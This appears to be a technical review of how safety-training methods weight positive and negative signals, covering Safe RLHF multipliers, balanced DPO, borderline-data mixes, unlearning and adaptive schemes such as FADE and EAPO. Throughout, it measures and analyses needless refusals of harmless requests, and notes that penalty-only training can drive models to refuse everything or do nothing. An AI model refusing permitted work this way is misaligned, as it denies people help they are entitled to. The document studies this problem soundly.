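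Dai and colleagues did sweep fixed values of λ, but only coarsely. As with adaptive weights in general, a fixed λ equal to the adaptive one's final value should in theory lead to the same best policy, so any lasting advantage of the adaptive λ must come from finding a value the sweep missed or from the path training took. Training with λ fixed at that final value would have separated these explanations. They also did not report a rate of needless refusals, so a lower helpfulness score might equally reflect refusals or worse answers.

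No multiplier, fixed or adaptive, can correct a mistaken cost model. Suppose a good answer to a harmless question has a reward of 3 and a refusal has a reward of 0, but the cost model wrongly gives the answer a cost of 1 and the refusal a cost of −2. With a multiplier of λ, the combined scores are 3 − λ and 2λ, so training favours the refusal once λ exceeds 1. Raising λ therefore produces needless refusals wherever the cost model scores alarming words as dangerous content.

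### A fixed penalty with a better judge of harm

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the original cost model often made this mistake. One reason is that rankings can outweigh labels in training. Five answers to a prompt supply ten comparisons but only five labels, and a comparison between two safe answers still pushes one of them towards the harmful side. In a test on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF model, the old cost model classified 94 as safe. A new one, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, classified 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of those. A misplaced zero point could account for part of the gap, but the old model's classifications were clearly far from the experts'.

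Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. If rewards lie between 0 and R, a penalty of λ keeps the average cost of the best policy at most R/λ above the limit. This guarantee is loose at practical settings. With R = 10, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 would require a penalty of 1,000, and they used a moderate value instead.

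Both errors were measured on XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that sound alarming and 200 harmful ones. Human judges found that the Safe RLHF model gave harmful answers to 21 of the harmful requests (10.5%) and needlessly refused 29 of the harmless ones (11.6%). The new model gave 9 harmful answers (4.5%) and 25 needless refusals (10.0%). The drop in harmful answers is substantial, but needless refusals differ by only four prompts. Because harmful answers fell without a rise in needless refusals, the new model seems to recognise harm better, as it should with a better cost model.

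The comparison doesn't settle whether fixed or adaptive weights are better, because the cost model and the penalty changed together. Pandit and colleagues tuned their fixed penalty by trying several values. The two papers reach opposite conclusions, each favouring its own method.

On 120 unfamiliar attack prompts, the new model gave 106 safe answers and the Safe RLHF model gave 22. But the judge was the cost model used to train the new model. The margin was much narrower when people compared the two models' answers to 1,172 prompts. Counting ties as half, they preferred the new model 59.5% of the time for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness.

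Other successors also change several things at once, so it is hard to learn much about the multiplier itself from their results. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one that replaces the average limit with a high-confidence guarantee, and another, SafeDPO, that turns the constrained problem into supervised learning. *BSO* (2026) describes others that use extra training stages, relabelled data or margins between safe and unsafe answers.

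An adaptive multiplier still needs tuning because its step size is itself a setting. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) found that lowering the step size from 1 to 0.001 reduced a ranking score from 0.711 to 0.488. Adding a quadratic penalty on violations made the results less sensitive to the step size.

Training can be just as sensitive to the size of a fixed penalty. *TherapyGym* (2026) trained therapy chatbots with GRPO and safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 without a penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1. Larger penalties often destabilised training, which the paper links to negative total rewards. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so a negative total can't be the cause by itself. A more likely cause is that differences in the penalty outweighed differences in therapeutic skill. *TherapyGym* did not track needless refusals in this comparison.

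### Balanced DPO

Weights can also act inside each pair of answers. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that DPO overfits when a model comprehends the preferred and dispreferred answers unequally. They measure comprehension as

average token entropy without the prompt − average token entropy with the prompt

and call the result mutual information. If the prompt lowers the average entropy from 2.0 to 1.2, the score is 0.8. "Comprehension" is a generous name for this quantity, since a model can be very certain about the next token and still expect a different one from the token in the answer.

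They calculated the scores for 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, half with harmless requests and half with harmful ones. For harmful requests, the preferred, safe answer tended to score higher, perhaps because cautious answers resemble each other. For harmless requests, the dispreferred answer tended to score higher.

To test whether the gap matters, Zhao and colleagues split the pairs at the median gap, keeping the proportion of harmful requests equal, and ran ordinary DPO on each half. The large-gap half produced a wider margin between the two answers during training but a less safe model. Mistral-7B's safety scores were higher after training on the small-gap half, by 1.3 points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and by 4 points on the harmful half of XSTest. These results fit their account of overfitting, but the halves may also have differed in length,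 topic or label quality, and 4 points on XSTest is only eight prompts.

Their method, B-DPO, gives the answer with the higher score a smaller weight. If I₊ and I₋ are the scores of the preferred and dispreferred answers, the weights are

w₊ = 2 · I₋^1.5 / (I₊^1.5 + I₋^1.5)

w₋ = 2 · I₊^1.5 / (I₊^1.5 + I₋^1.5)

B-DPO's two weights always add up to 2, as in ordinary DPO, and a further factor restores DPO's usual step size for each pair. With scores of 0.8 for a safe answer and 0.4 for an unsafe one, the weights are 0.52 and 1.48, a per-response ratio of 0.35. Given the pattern in the scores, B-DPO tends to strengthen the negative signal on harmful requests and the positive signal on harmless ones. Using one fixed ratio for each type of request might therefore have much the same effect, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

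The table gives the percentage of safe responses on four tests. GCG and PAIR are automated attacks. The last column averages scores for mathematics, factual knowledge, robustness to altered text, and agreement with human judgments of good answers.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | XSTest, harmful half | GCG | PAIR | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | None | 80.5 | 82.5 | 97.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
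| | DPO | 84.0 | 81.5 | 93.5 | 76.0 | 57.5 |
| | B-DPO | 92.0 | 84.5 | 98.6 | 80.0 | 57.8 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 47.1 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 32.0 | 50.5 |
| | DPO | 70.3 | 79.0 | 65.3 | 72.0 | 48.8 |
| | B-DPO | 73.5 | 82.5 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 48.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | None | 67.5 | 80.5 | 75.4 | 44.0 | 39.1 |
| | DPO | 78.9 | 82.0 | 90.5 | 56.0 | 39.5 |
| | B-DPO | 85.6 | 87.5 | 90.9 | 58.0 | 39.5 |

B-DPO was safer than DPO on every test with every model, and general ability hardly changed. DPO also improved most scores here, although it had weakened refusals in the earlier experiments on likelihood displacement. This may be because Zhao and colleagues kept only pairs of a safe and an unsafe answer for harmful requests, whereas most pairs in those experiments contained two refusals.

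The effect of the weights is harder to isolate. On Qwen2-7B, the weights alone raised the StrongReject score from 84.0 to 85.3, the extra factor alone raised it to 86.6, and the two together raised it to 92.0. With equal weights the factor is 1, so the factor-only run should have been ordinary DPO, unless the factor was still computed from the unequal weights. Its 2.6-point gain therefore reflects either random variation between runs or a change in how much each pair counts. Zhao and colleagues also chose the exponent of 1.5 by its StrongReject score, so that benchmark is biased in the final method's favor.

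The larger problem is that the B-DPO evaluation left out the harmless prompts in XSTest. A model that refused everything would have scored 100% on all four safety tests, and the general benchmarks contain few requests that a cautious model would be likely to refuse. B-DPO may have taught models to recognise harm better or only made them refuse more.

### How much of the data should teach refusal

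Studies of training data more often measure both harmful answers and needless refusals. Most use supervised fine-tuning, where refusals and helpful answers are both positive examples, so they vary the balance between two desired behaviours rather than between positive and negative signals.

In the most systematic study, *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different amounts of safety data (harmful requests with safe replies) and borderline data (harmless requests that sound harmful, with helpful replies). Each cell shows the percentage of harmful answers, then the percentage of needless refusals, on their validation prompts.

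| Safety examples | No borderline examples | 600 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 / 13.0 | 1.90 / 3.2 | 1.60 / 1.2 | 1.50 / 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.85 / 12.0 | 1.45 / 4.0 | 1.10 / 1.4 | 1.20 / 1.8 |
| 1,400 | 0.80 / 12.2 | 1.15 / 5.0 | 1.10 / 2.0 | 1.05 / 1.6 |

The first 600 borderline examples cut needless refusals by more than half but slightly increased harmful answers. Adding more examples reduced needless refusals further without increasing harmful answers, so in that range the extra data improved the trade-off. However, the validation prompts came from the same sources as the training data, which makes them easier than unfamiliar prompts.

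Li and colleagues compared three training sets of 2,400 examples each on nine outside benchmarks. Safety data alone gave 2.1% harmful answers and 56.5% needless refusals. Borderline data alone gave 27.4% harmful answers and 18.1% needless refusals, and an equal mix gave 4.4% and 27.7%. Which set is best depends on K, the number of times worse a harmful answer is than a needless refusal. If 5% of such requests are harmful, the mix is best in expectation for any K between about 8 and 240, which includes both values of K in the chemicals example.

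Li and colleagues rank datasets by a single score that combines the two errors, which hides this dependence. Their mix had lower average rates of both errors than WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 examples, with both models they trained. Compared with TRIDENT-Edge, which has 19,000 examples, the mix did better on one error and worse on the other. With Qwen3.5-9B, the mix gave 9.7% harmful answers and 15.9% needless refusals, while TRIDENT-Edge gave 2.8% and 40.4%. A developer with a high enough K would prefer the model trained on TRIDENT-Edge.

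In other experiments too, harmless examples removed many refusals but modestly reduced safety. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) kept a set of attack prompts constant and added an equal number of harmless prompts written in the same style. With an 8-billion-parameter model, attack success rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. Refusals of harmless prompts in that style fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, and refusals of plain harmless prompts fell from 32–36% to 14–17%. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that as few as 100 harmless examples significantly reduced needless refusals, while attack success stayed between 4.0% and 7.3%.

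The share of harmless data can fall by accident. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers greatly increased the number of refusal examples but kept the number of general examples the same. General data fell from about 49% to 10.6% of the mix, and needless refusals nearly doubled. Restoring the share mostly fixed the problem. The test had only 34 harmless prompts, so the size of the change is uncertain.

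The share of safety examples matters less when the examples are poor. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned chat models on ordinary tasks such as mathematics, with one safety example for every 100 task examples. Without safety data, attacks on the Llama model succeeded 20.2% of the time. Adding random examples from one public safety dataset lowered this to 7.5%, but those from another raised it to 59.2%, probably because some of its supposedly safe answers were not safe. Selecting examples where the model's own reply fell furthest short of the safe reference lowered attack success to 4.3% with the first dataset and 13.7% with the second. When Zhang and colleagues increased the share of safety data, lower attack success generally came with more refusals of harmless XSTest prompts.

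Reinforcement learning also shifts the balance between the two errors. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety stage with five harmful prompts for every harmless one. Refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and compliance with harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later distillation stage lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised compliance with harmless ones by 9.9%. If each change is relative to the stage before, the two stages together raised refusals of harmful requests by about 3.5% and lowered compliance with harmless ones by about 1.6%. In an earlier comparison with the same data and recipe, increasing the model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters reduced needless refusals by 48.7% and performance on harmful requests by only 3.1%. A plausible reason for this difference is that the larger model was better at recognizing harmless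 requests.

Training can also use different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) used a safety reward on harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward on harmless ones, and found a better trade-off between harmful answers and needless refusals than when training on harmful prompts alone.

### Training on disapproved answers alone

Negative-only training worked well on mathematics problems when the model already gave right answers a reasonable probability, since the probability taken from wrong answers could move to right ones. In safety training, a penalty on harmful answers does not favor a helpful, safe reply over a blunt refusal or nonsense.

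*RLVP* (2026) tested penalties on agent tasks, where a model acts over many steps. When training penalized bad actions but didn't reward finishing the task, task success fell to zero in every run, because doing nothing avoids every penalty. A chatbot trained this way could similarly avoid penalties by refusing everything. The paper recommends pairing each penalty with a credit for doing the right thing.

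Machine unlearning is a more controlled form of negative-only training. Developers first used it to remove private information from trained models. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to bad answers, which are cheaper to collect than good ones. The basic loss is the log-probability of the bad answers plus a penalty on the squared change in the model's parameters. The penalty stops the log-probability from falling without limit.

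They then analyze how unlearning one answer affects alignment, which they define as expected reward. For small changes, the effect is proportional to the dot product of two directions in parameter space: the one that lowers the answer's probability and the one that raises expected reward. Unlearning raises expected reward when these directions agree, but can lower it when they conflict, which may happen if the bad answer shares useful features with good ones, such as clear explanations.

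Feng and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 with 150 random groups of 32 bad answers. Unlearning improved alignment for some groups and worsened it for others, by widely varying amounts. Their method, U2A, therefore gives each bad answer its own weight, often zero, chosen to maximise expected reward. This is a good argument against a uniform negative weight. However, the method doesn't learn from negative examples alone, because the reward that sets the weights has to reflect what good answers look like. And since the reward is a single number, it's impossible to tell from a higher value which of the two safety errors has become less common.

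### The missing experiment

No known study varies only the relative weight of positive and negative signals and measures all three of harmful compliance, needless refusal and behaviour on unfamiliar attacks. Safe RLHF compared weights but measured preferences instead of error rates. Balanced DPO changed the weights within pairs and tested attacks, but it did not measure needless refusals. Li and colleagues measured all three outcomes, but they varied the data and used a method with no negative signal. The KTO paper suggests that heavier penalties may suit toxicity prevention, but no such study has tested this.

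In a simple experiment, a developer could train models on the same set of safe and unsafe answers, varying the ratio of the per-response weights while keeping their sum constant. The developer would then plot harmful answers against needless refusals for each model, once on familiar requests and once on attacks absent from training. A model with a single refusal token, tested at different thresholds, would supply a reference curve. If every ratio gave a point on that curve, weighting would do no more than adjusting the threshold after training. Points below the curve would mean that the weights had improved the model's recognition of harm.

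## Adaptive weights against fixed weights

An adaptive weight changes during training, either on a preset schedule or in response to measurements such as the model's accuracy or entropy. The classical prediction is that it performs little better than a well-tuned fixed weight, and the evidence from classifiers mostly supports this. The evidence from language models is more favourable to adaptive weights, but few of the comparisons include a well-tuned fixed weight.

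### The record from classifiers and multi-task training

Focal loss, which Lin and colleagues introduced for object detection in 2017, is a well-known form of adaptive weighting for classifiers. It multiplies the log loss on each example by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct class. With γ = 2, an example at q = 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss and one at q = 0.5 keeps 25%, so training concentrates on hard examples. Unlike focal loss, KTO reduces the influence of very hard examples as well as easy ones.

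The focal loss makes the classifier's probabilities less well calibrated. Suppose 80% of a group of similar cases are positive. The ordinary log loss is lowest when the classifier outputs 80%, but the focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 63%. The classifier still picks the more likely class, but it understates that class's probability.

Other methods learn a weight for each example. One design holds out a small set of clean examples, estimates how a step on each training example would change the loss on that set, and gives more weight to the examples that would lower that loss. This can help when some labels are wrong, since the clean set supplies information that the training set lacks.

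*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) addresses weights that change during training. ERM (empirical risk minimisation) is ordinary training on the average loss. Its proof covers weights that converge. Once they are close to their final values, each step shrinks the remaining error by at least a fixed proportion, so the training loss falls to zero.

A linear model with squared loss shows why the weights then stop mattering. Each training step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the model has more parameters than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, these steps can reach only one setting of the parameters that fits every example exactly. Training ends there whatever the weights were, as long as none of them fades to zero. The argument assumes a fixed dataset and long training, so it applies better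 to image classifiers than to a language model that keeps writing new answers.

Multi-task learning is a closer parallel to alignment training, because one network is trained on several losses that may conflict. The simplest approach minimizes a weighted sum of the losses with constant weights. Adaptive optimizers instead compute a separate gradient for each task and use these to rebalance the tasks at every step. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the losses, with standard regularization, matched or beat complex optimizers in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The paper suggests that many of these optimizers work partly as regularization.

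*Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) tested the prediction more directly by retraining on three datasets with the weights from adaptive runs held constant. The results were competitive, although some fixed weights made training less stable. The adaptive weights had all settled at constants late in training, which explains why fixing them reduced performance so little.

Adaptive methods are still useful, because the fixed weights came from the adaptive runs. Finding good weights by trial and error can take many runs. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search that takes less compute and chooses constant weights from measurements such as how similar the tasks' gradients are in size.

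### Meta's sweep of fixed weights

The most detailed comparison for language models is the July 2026 study by Decugis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Meta's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They then tested the models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and on AIME mathematics problems, which the reinforcement learning did not cover.

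Decugis and colleagues started from GRPO with a mean baseline, where the positive and negative masses are equal, and divided the weight on each wrong answer by a constant δ. The total ratio of positive to negative mass is then δ, so values above 1 favour successes and values below 1 favour failures.

Favouring successes made entropy collapse, as in earlier experiments on mathematics. The paper's explanation is a formula in which the change in entropy includes the term

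(positive mass − negative mass) × entropy

This term cannot be the cause, because it is positive when successes have more mass, and by the formula a positive term would raise entropy. It should also vanish for answers from the current model, since subtracting the average advantage from each advantage removes the term without changing the expected update. Sampling noise, stale answers and clipping are more likely causes, and all three could occur in this study's asynchronous system.

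Giving failures more weight made the model learn quickly at first, but its reward later declined. To see what had changed, Decugis and colleagues subtracted the starting model's parameters from the trained model's. They focused on the output layer, which turns hidden vectors into token scores, and split its change into independent directions. In 7B models trained with more weight on failures, one direction accounted for 78% to 96% of the squared size of the change, compared with about 62% in models trained with balanced weighting.

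That direction mostly lowered the scores of tokens that don't belong in code, such as Chinese or Russian text. The proposed reason is that wrong answers differ from each other more than right ones do, so their gradients partly cancel when added, leaving mainly what they have in common. An intervention supports the idea that the learning was concentrated near the output. When the researchers periodically reset the last four layers towards their starting values, a model trained with δ = 0.5 lost most of its gains, while a balanced model improved.

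The effect was weaker in the 32B model, where one direction accounted for 45.6% of the change when training favoured failures and 2.2% when it was balanced. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to model size. But the 32B run used δ = 0.8, a much milder bias than the 0.3 and 0.5 used in the 7B runs, so the choice of δ may explain part of the difference.

It is also unclear how much harm the concentration does. With δ = 0.5, the 7B model scored 35.7% with one attempt on the newer version of LiveCodeBench, compared with 37.4% for balanced weights, but it scored 43.1% on AIME 2024, compared with 37.9%. Its pass@100 was about two points lower on both benchmarks. Favouring failures thus slightly reduced the variety of solutions, but the model still improved on mathematics.

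### The FADE rule

Decugis and colleagues' second kind of fixed weight changes how much emphasis each problem gets. It multiplies all of GRPO's weights by (1 − p)^(α − 1), where p is the share of correct answers to the problem. With α = 1, this is plain GRPO. With α = 2, the positive and negative masses both peak on problems the model solves a third of the time.

FADE (Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy) combines both adjustments and sets them by feedback. The name refers to focal loss, which inspired the reduced weight on easy problems. After each batch, the method updates running averages of the solve rate, P, and the entropy, H, and calculates

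α = 3(1 − P) / (2P), kept between 1 and 3

δ = 1 + H − H*, kept between 0.3 and 1

H* is a target entropy that the developer chooses. At a solve rate of one third or less, α is 3 and training concentrates on hard problems. α falls to 1.5 at a solve rate of 50% and to 1 at 60%. Right and wrong answers get equal total weight while entropy is above H*, and the weight shifts towards wrong answers as entropy drops below it. With H* = 1, an entropy of 0.6 gives δ = 0.6, so wrong answers get 1.67 times the total weight of right ones.

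As printed, the FADE algorithm gives the newest batch 98% of the weight in each running average. That provides hardly any smoothing, so a developer who reimplements FADE should check whether the two coefficients are swapped.

The table compares FADE with three fixed schemes. The asymmetric scheme gives each right answer a weight of (1 − p)² and each wrong one p², so the ratio of total weight on right answers to total weight on wrong ones is (1 − p)/p. This favours right answers on hard problems and wrong answers on easy ones. "Steps" marks when the researchers judged that the scores had levelled off.

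| Model | Scheme | Steps | LiveCodeBench v5 pass@1 | LiveCodeBench v6 pass@100 | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 20,000 | 52.6 | 62.5 | 37.9 | 24.6 |
| | Hard problems, α = 2 | 50,000 | 56.3 | 66.0 | 41.8 | 26.6 |
| | Asymmetric | 20,000 | 56.1 | 64.9 | 41.1 | 27.4 |
| | FADE | 30,000 | 56.1 | 68.2 | 44.5 | 28.6 |
| 32B | GRPO | 13,400 | 77.3 | 83.7 | 58.4 | 46.1 |
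| | Hard problems, α = 2 | 17,500 | 77.9 | 82.9 | 41.2 | 27.4 |
| | Asymmetric | 15,000 | 78.7 | 83.3 | 70.3 | 58.7 |
| | FADE | 15,000 | 78.9 | 85.3 | 64.6 | 52.7 |

Decugis and colleagues' headline result is that FADE reached its peak pass@1 about 20,000 steps before the best fixed scheme with the 7B model and about 2,000 steps before it with the 32B model. At 7B, that fixed scheme is α = 2, but the asymmetric scheme matched FADE's 56.1% after 20,000 steps, 10,000 fewer than FADE needed. At 32B, the asymmetric scheme came within 0.2 points of FADE in the same number of steps. The speed claim therefore depends on defining the best fixed scheme as the one with the highest final score, even when its lead is 0.2 points.

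The step counts may also partly reflect the size of the updates. In a separate measurement, the gradients under α = 2 were 0.27 times as large as GRPO's. The researchers raised the learning rate to compensate when they compared entropy, but they describe the main runs as sharing one set-up.

The evidence for FADE is stronger on variety. Its pass@100 on the newer LiveCodeBench was higher than the best fixed scheme's by 2.2 points at 7B and 1.6 points at 32B. On mathematics, the ranking depends on the model. FADE had the best single-attempt scores in the table at 7B, but the asymmetric scheme beat it by about six points on both competitions at 32B. The reported uncertainties come from resampling answers rather than repeating the training, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

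The strongest argument for adaptive weights is that one fixed scheme transferred poorly from a 7B model to a 32B model. Setting α to 2 helped the 7B model on every measure in the table, but lowered the 32B model's AIME scores by 17 to 19 points compared with GRPO. FADE improved on GRPO with both models, but so did the asymmetric scheme, whose formula never changed. That formula responds to the success rate on each problem, as GRPO's weights do, so the "fixed" schemes in this study already contain some feedback.

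### What the ablations test

Decugis and colleagues tested which parts of FADE mattered by removing some of them in the 7B runs. Entropy collapsed when they kept only the adjustment for solve rate, and the model lost variety when they kept only the adjustment for entropy. Setting both α and δ from entropy also lowered pass@10 and pass@100.

A further test replaced the feedback with a fixed schedule, a logarithmic curve fitted to the values from FADE's own 7B run. This also reduced variety, and the FADE paper concludes that the weights have to respond to what happens during training. But the fitted curve is nearly flat, with α falling from 2 to 1.92 and δ from 1 to 0.80 over the whole run.

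The curve seems more likely to fit badly than well, because the researchers report an average solve rate of 0.3 midway through training at 7B, and FADE's rule sets α to 3 at that rate. If the fit is bad, the timetable would be weak evidence about schedules in general. If the fit is good, FADE barely changed its own settings, and the researchers should also have tested a fixed α of 2 with a δ of about 0.9.

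### Sign and difficulty are not independent

The study treats the balance between right and wrong answers and the emphasis between easy and hard problems as two separate choices. They are separate in the formulas for the masses but not in the expected update. For answers from the current model, the average gradients g₊ and g₋ satisfy p·g₊ + (1 − p)·g₋ = 0. When δ divides the weight on wrong answers, the update for one problem becomes

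p(1 − p) · g₊ − [p(1 − p)/δ] · g₋ = p · g₊ · [(1 − p) + p/δ]

The bracket equals 1 when δ = 1. When δ = 0.5, it equals 1.25 for a problem the model solves 25% of the time and 1.75 for one it solves 75% of the time. Favouring failures therefore also gives more weight to easy problems, by a factor of 1.4 in this example. In the ideal case, its only other effect is a longer step.

The same calculation applies within FADE. With α = 2 and δ = 1, a problem with a 25% solve rate has three times the multiplier of one with a 75% solve rate. If falling entropy lowers δ to 0.5, that ratio falls to 2.1, even though α has not changed. For the asymmetric scheme, the bracketed term is (1 − p)² + p², which is 0.625 at both solve rates and 0.5 at 50%. The scheme's good results therefore did not depend on favouring hard problems over easy ones.

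Some of the effects that Decugis and colleagues attribute to sign may therefore come from difficulty. An experiment could separate the two by dividing both weights by (1 − p) + p/δ on every problem, which would preserve the total ratio of δ but remove the change in emphasis. AGPO comes close to this design, and its results suggest that the balance has some effect of its own.

### The settings of an adaptive rule

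FADE requires choosing a target entropy instead of δ, and that choice also matters. Decugis and colleagues tried three targets with the 7B model.

| Target entropy | Steps at measurement | Output-layer change in one direction (%) | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33,000 | 54.4 | 41.9 | 27.8 |
| 1.0 | 40,000 | 88.2 | 44.5 | 28.6 |
| 1.3 | 30,000 | 91.2 | 44.3 | 31.3 |

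At the highest target, entropy soon fell below the required level and the rule kept giving failures more weight. This produced the concentrated change that FADE was meant to prevent. The recommended target of 1.0 only delayed the concentration, which rose from 55.9% at 10,000 steps to 88.2% at 40,000. Yet the model with the most concentrated change had the best score on AIME 2025 and nearly the best on AIME 2024. Either the concentration does less harm than the researchers suppose, or the benefits of heavier penalties outweigh that harm.

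The rule also depends on the scale of entropy, so it would correct a model that starts with low entropy less strongly. Decugis and colleagues recommend a target of half the initial entropy. A model that starts at 0.6 would have a target of 0.3, and δ could not fall below 0.7 even if entropy reached zero.

Entropy may not be the best quantity to control. Across Decugis and colleagues' fixed schemes, it did not correlate with pass@100 or learning speed. Even so, holding entropy steady is becoming common. According to Decugis and colleagues, Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 does this by adjusting the upper clipping margin.

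### Entropy feedback in EAPO

Zeng and colleagues also respond to entropy, but they change the weight on good answers. In EAPO, bad answers always have a weight of 1, while good ones have

0.2 × current entropy / initial entropy

with an upper limit of 2. If entropy halves, the weight on good answers falls to 0.1. If it doubles, the weight rises to 0.4. Because the rule uses a ratio, it works the same way for models with different initial entropies.

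The best fixed weights scored slightly higher than EAPO on both RJUA and CMD (0.521 to 0.516 on CMD). The paper's main comparison doesn't show this because its only unequal fixed weighting uses a weight of 0.1 on good answers. On RJUA, the best fixed weight was 0.2, which is also EAPO's starting value. Entropy rose sharply in that run but stayed steady under EAPO, so steadier entropy did not lead to better answers.

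EAPO's advantage is that a poor starting weight does little harm. When Zeng and colleagues varied the fixed weight from 0.05 to 0.2, the score for shared wording with the reference answer varied by 0.074 on RJUA, compared with 0.011 when they varied EAPO's starting weight. Scores for similarity in meaning also varied less with EAPO on both RJUA and CMD. On CMD, the score for shared wording varied by about 0.01 with both methods.

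With a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EAPO scored 0.675 on RJUA and a fixed weight of 0.1 scored 0.668. Two nominally identical GRPO runs in the study differed by the same amount, and Zeng and colleagues report no sweep of fixed weights for this model. A developer who can do only one run may prefer EAPO, but a small search over fixed weights would probably do as well.

### A timetable for token weights

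A3PO, the method of Tang and colleagues, has "adaptive" in its full name but changes its weights on a fixed schedule. It starts by doubling the advantage of the least probable 20% of tokens in right answers and the most probable 20% in wrong answers, since both changes tend to preserve entropy. The multiplier then falls by 0.005 per step, regardless of any measurement of the model, until it reaches 1 at step 200 of 300.

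The full method did better than every alternative on all three models. It scored 2.5 to 3.4 points higher on average over five benchmarks than training with Zhu and colleagues' fixed ratio of 0.1. An ablation with Qwen3-8B-Base on the three mathematics benchmarks shows where the gain came from.

| Token weights | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 26.1 | 84.5 | 48.3 |
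| Doubled throughout | 37.5 | 27.1 | 90.9 | 51.8 |
| Doubled, then reduced on a timetable | 37.8 | 30.4 | 91.3 | 53.2 |

Choosing which tokens to emphasise accounts for 3.5 of the 4.9 points, and the timetable for the other 1.4. Most of the timetable's contribution comes from the 30 problems of AIME 2025.

The fixed multiplier was also a weak comparison. It stayed at 2, while the scheduled multiplier averaged about 1.33 over 300 steps. Since heavier penalties can destabilise training, a smaller constant might have avoided some of the harm. The researchers tuned the starting multiplier, the rate of decline and the share of tokens for the scheduled version. RLEC's schedule for scaling rewards had a similarly uncertain benefit.

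### Adapting to problems and strategies

Some methods keep the total ratio at 1 but change which problems count most. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* studies several such rules. The simplest divides the ordinary advantage by the success rate p. A right answer then gets an advantage of (1 − p)/p and a wrong one gets −1, so problems the model rarely solves count more.

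The benefit depended on the model's initial accuracy. On number puzzles, a 3-billion-parameter model that started at about 2.5% reached roughly 80% with this rule and 74% with GRPO. Three independent runs gave similar results. On school mathematics, a model that started at 1.3% improved slightly more with hard-problem weighting than with GRPO. Two models that had already learned to reason from examples, and started at 30% to 40%, did equally well with either method. This fits Decugis and colleagues' finding that the smaller model gained more from hard problems, and supports their idea of relaxing the emphasis on them as accuracy rises.

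The rule does change the balance in one case, when all answers to a problem are wrong. Each answer then still gets a weight of −1, whereas GRPO makes no update. Removing this signal worsened the results on the number puzzles. On school mathematics, where the model at first got every answer wrong on most problems, the researchers switched the signal off for the first 50 to 100 steps because it would have dominated training. Penalizing every answer to an unsolved problem can evidently help, but not when such problems make up most of the data.

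The baseline can also adapt within a problem. In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) had the model propose several solution strategies and write eight answers using each of four of them. They then shifted the baseline for each strategy by λ times the difference between that strategy's mean reward and the overall mean. Suppose 40% of all answers are right, but 75% of those using one strategy are. With λ = −0.3, the baseline for that strategy falls from 0.4 to 0.295, which strengthens the reward for its right answers and weakens the penalty for its wrong ones. With λ = 0.3, the baseline rises to 0.505, which has the opposite effect. The advantages still add up to zero over the whole group.

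A λ of −0.3 worked best. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised average pass@16 over four mathematics competitions by 3.8 points and pass@1 by 1.0, compared with the same sampling without a shift. Attaching each shift to the wrong strategy lowered pass@16 below its level without a shift, so the strategies' success rates carried useful information.

The comparison with ordinary GRPO is less favourable, because training with written strategies lowered scores to begin with. The method's average pass@16 was 1.7 points higher than GRPO's for the Qwen model and 0.5 points higher for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, but its pass@1 was 0.2 and 2.0 points lower, respectively.

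The baseline here is set from measurements, but λ is fixed. Setting λ to −0.7 lowered average pass@16 by three points compared with no shift. Zhou and colleagues tested different values only on the Qwen model and left an adaptive λ to future work. Each strategy's mean comes from only eight answers, with a standard error of up to 0.18, so a rule that adjusted λ from the same data would rely on very noisy estimates.

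### Adaptive drift penalties

Developers can also adapt β, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. A controller used in early RLHF measures the divergence from the reference model after each batch, then raises β if the divergence is above a target and lowers it if below. Some variants of DPO instead adjust β according to the margins between preferred and dispreferred answers.

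Changing β differs from changing the balance between positive and negative signals. In the idealised case, doubling β has the same effect on the best policy as halving both weights, which leaves their ratio unchanged. In DPO, β also determines how large a margin has to be before a pair loses its influence on training.

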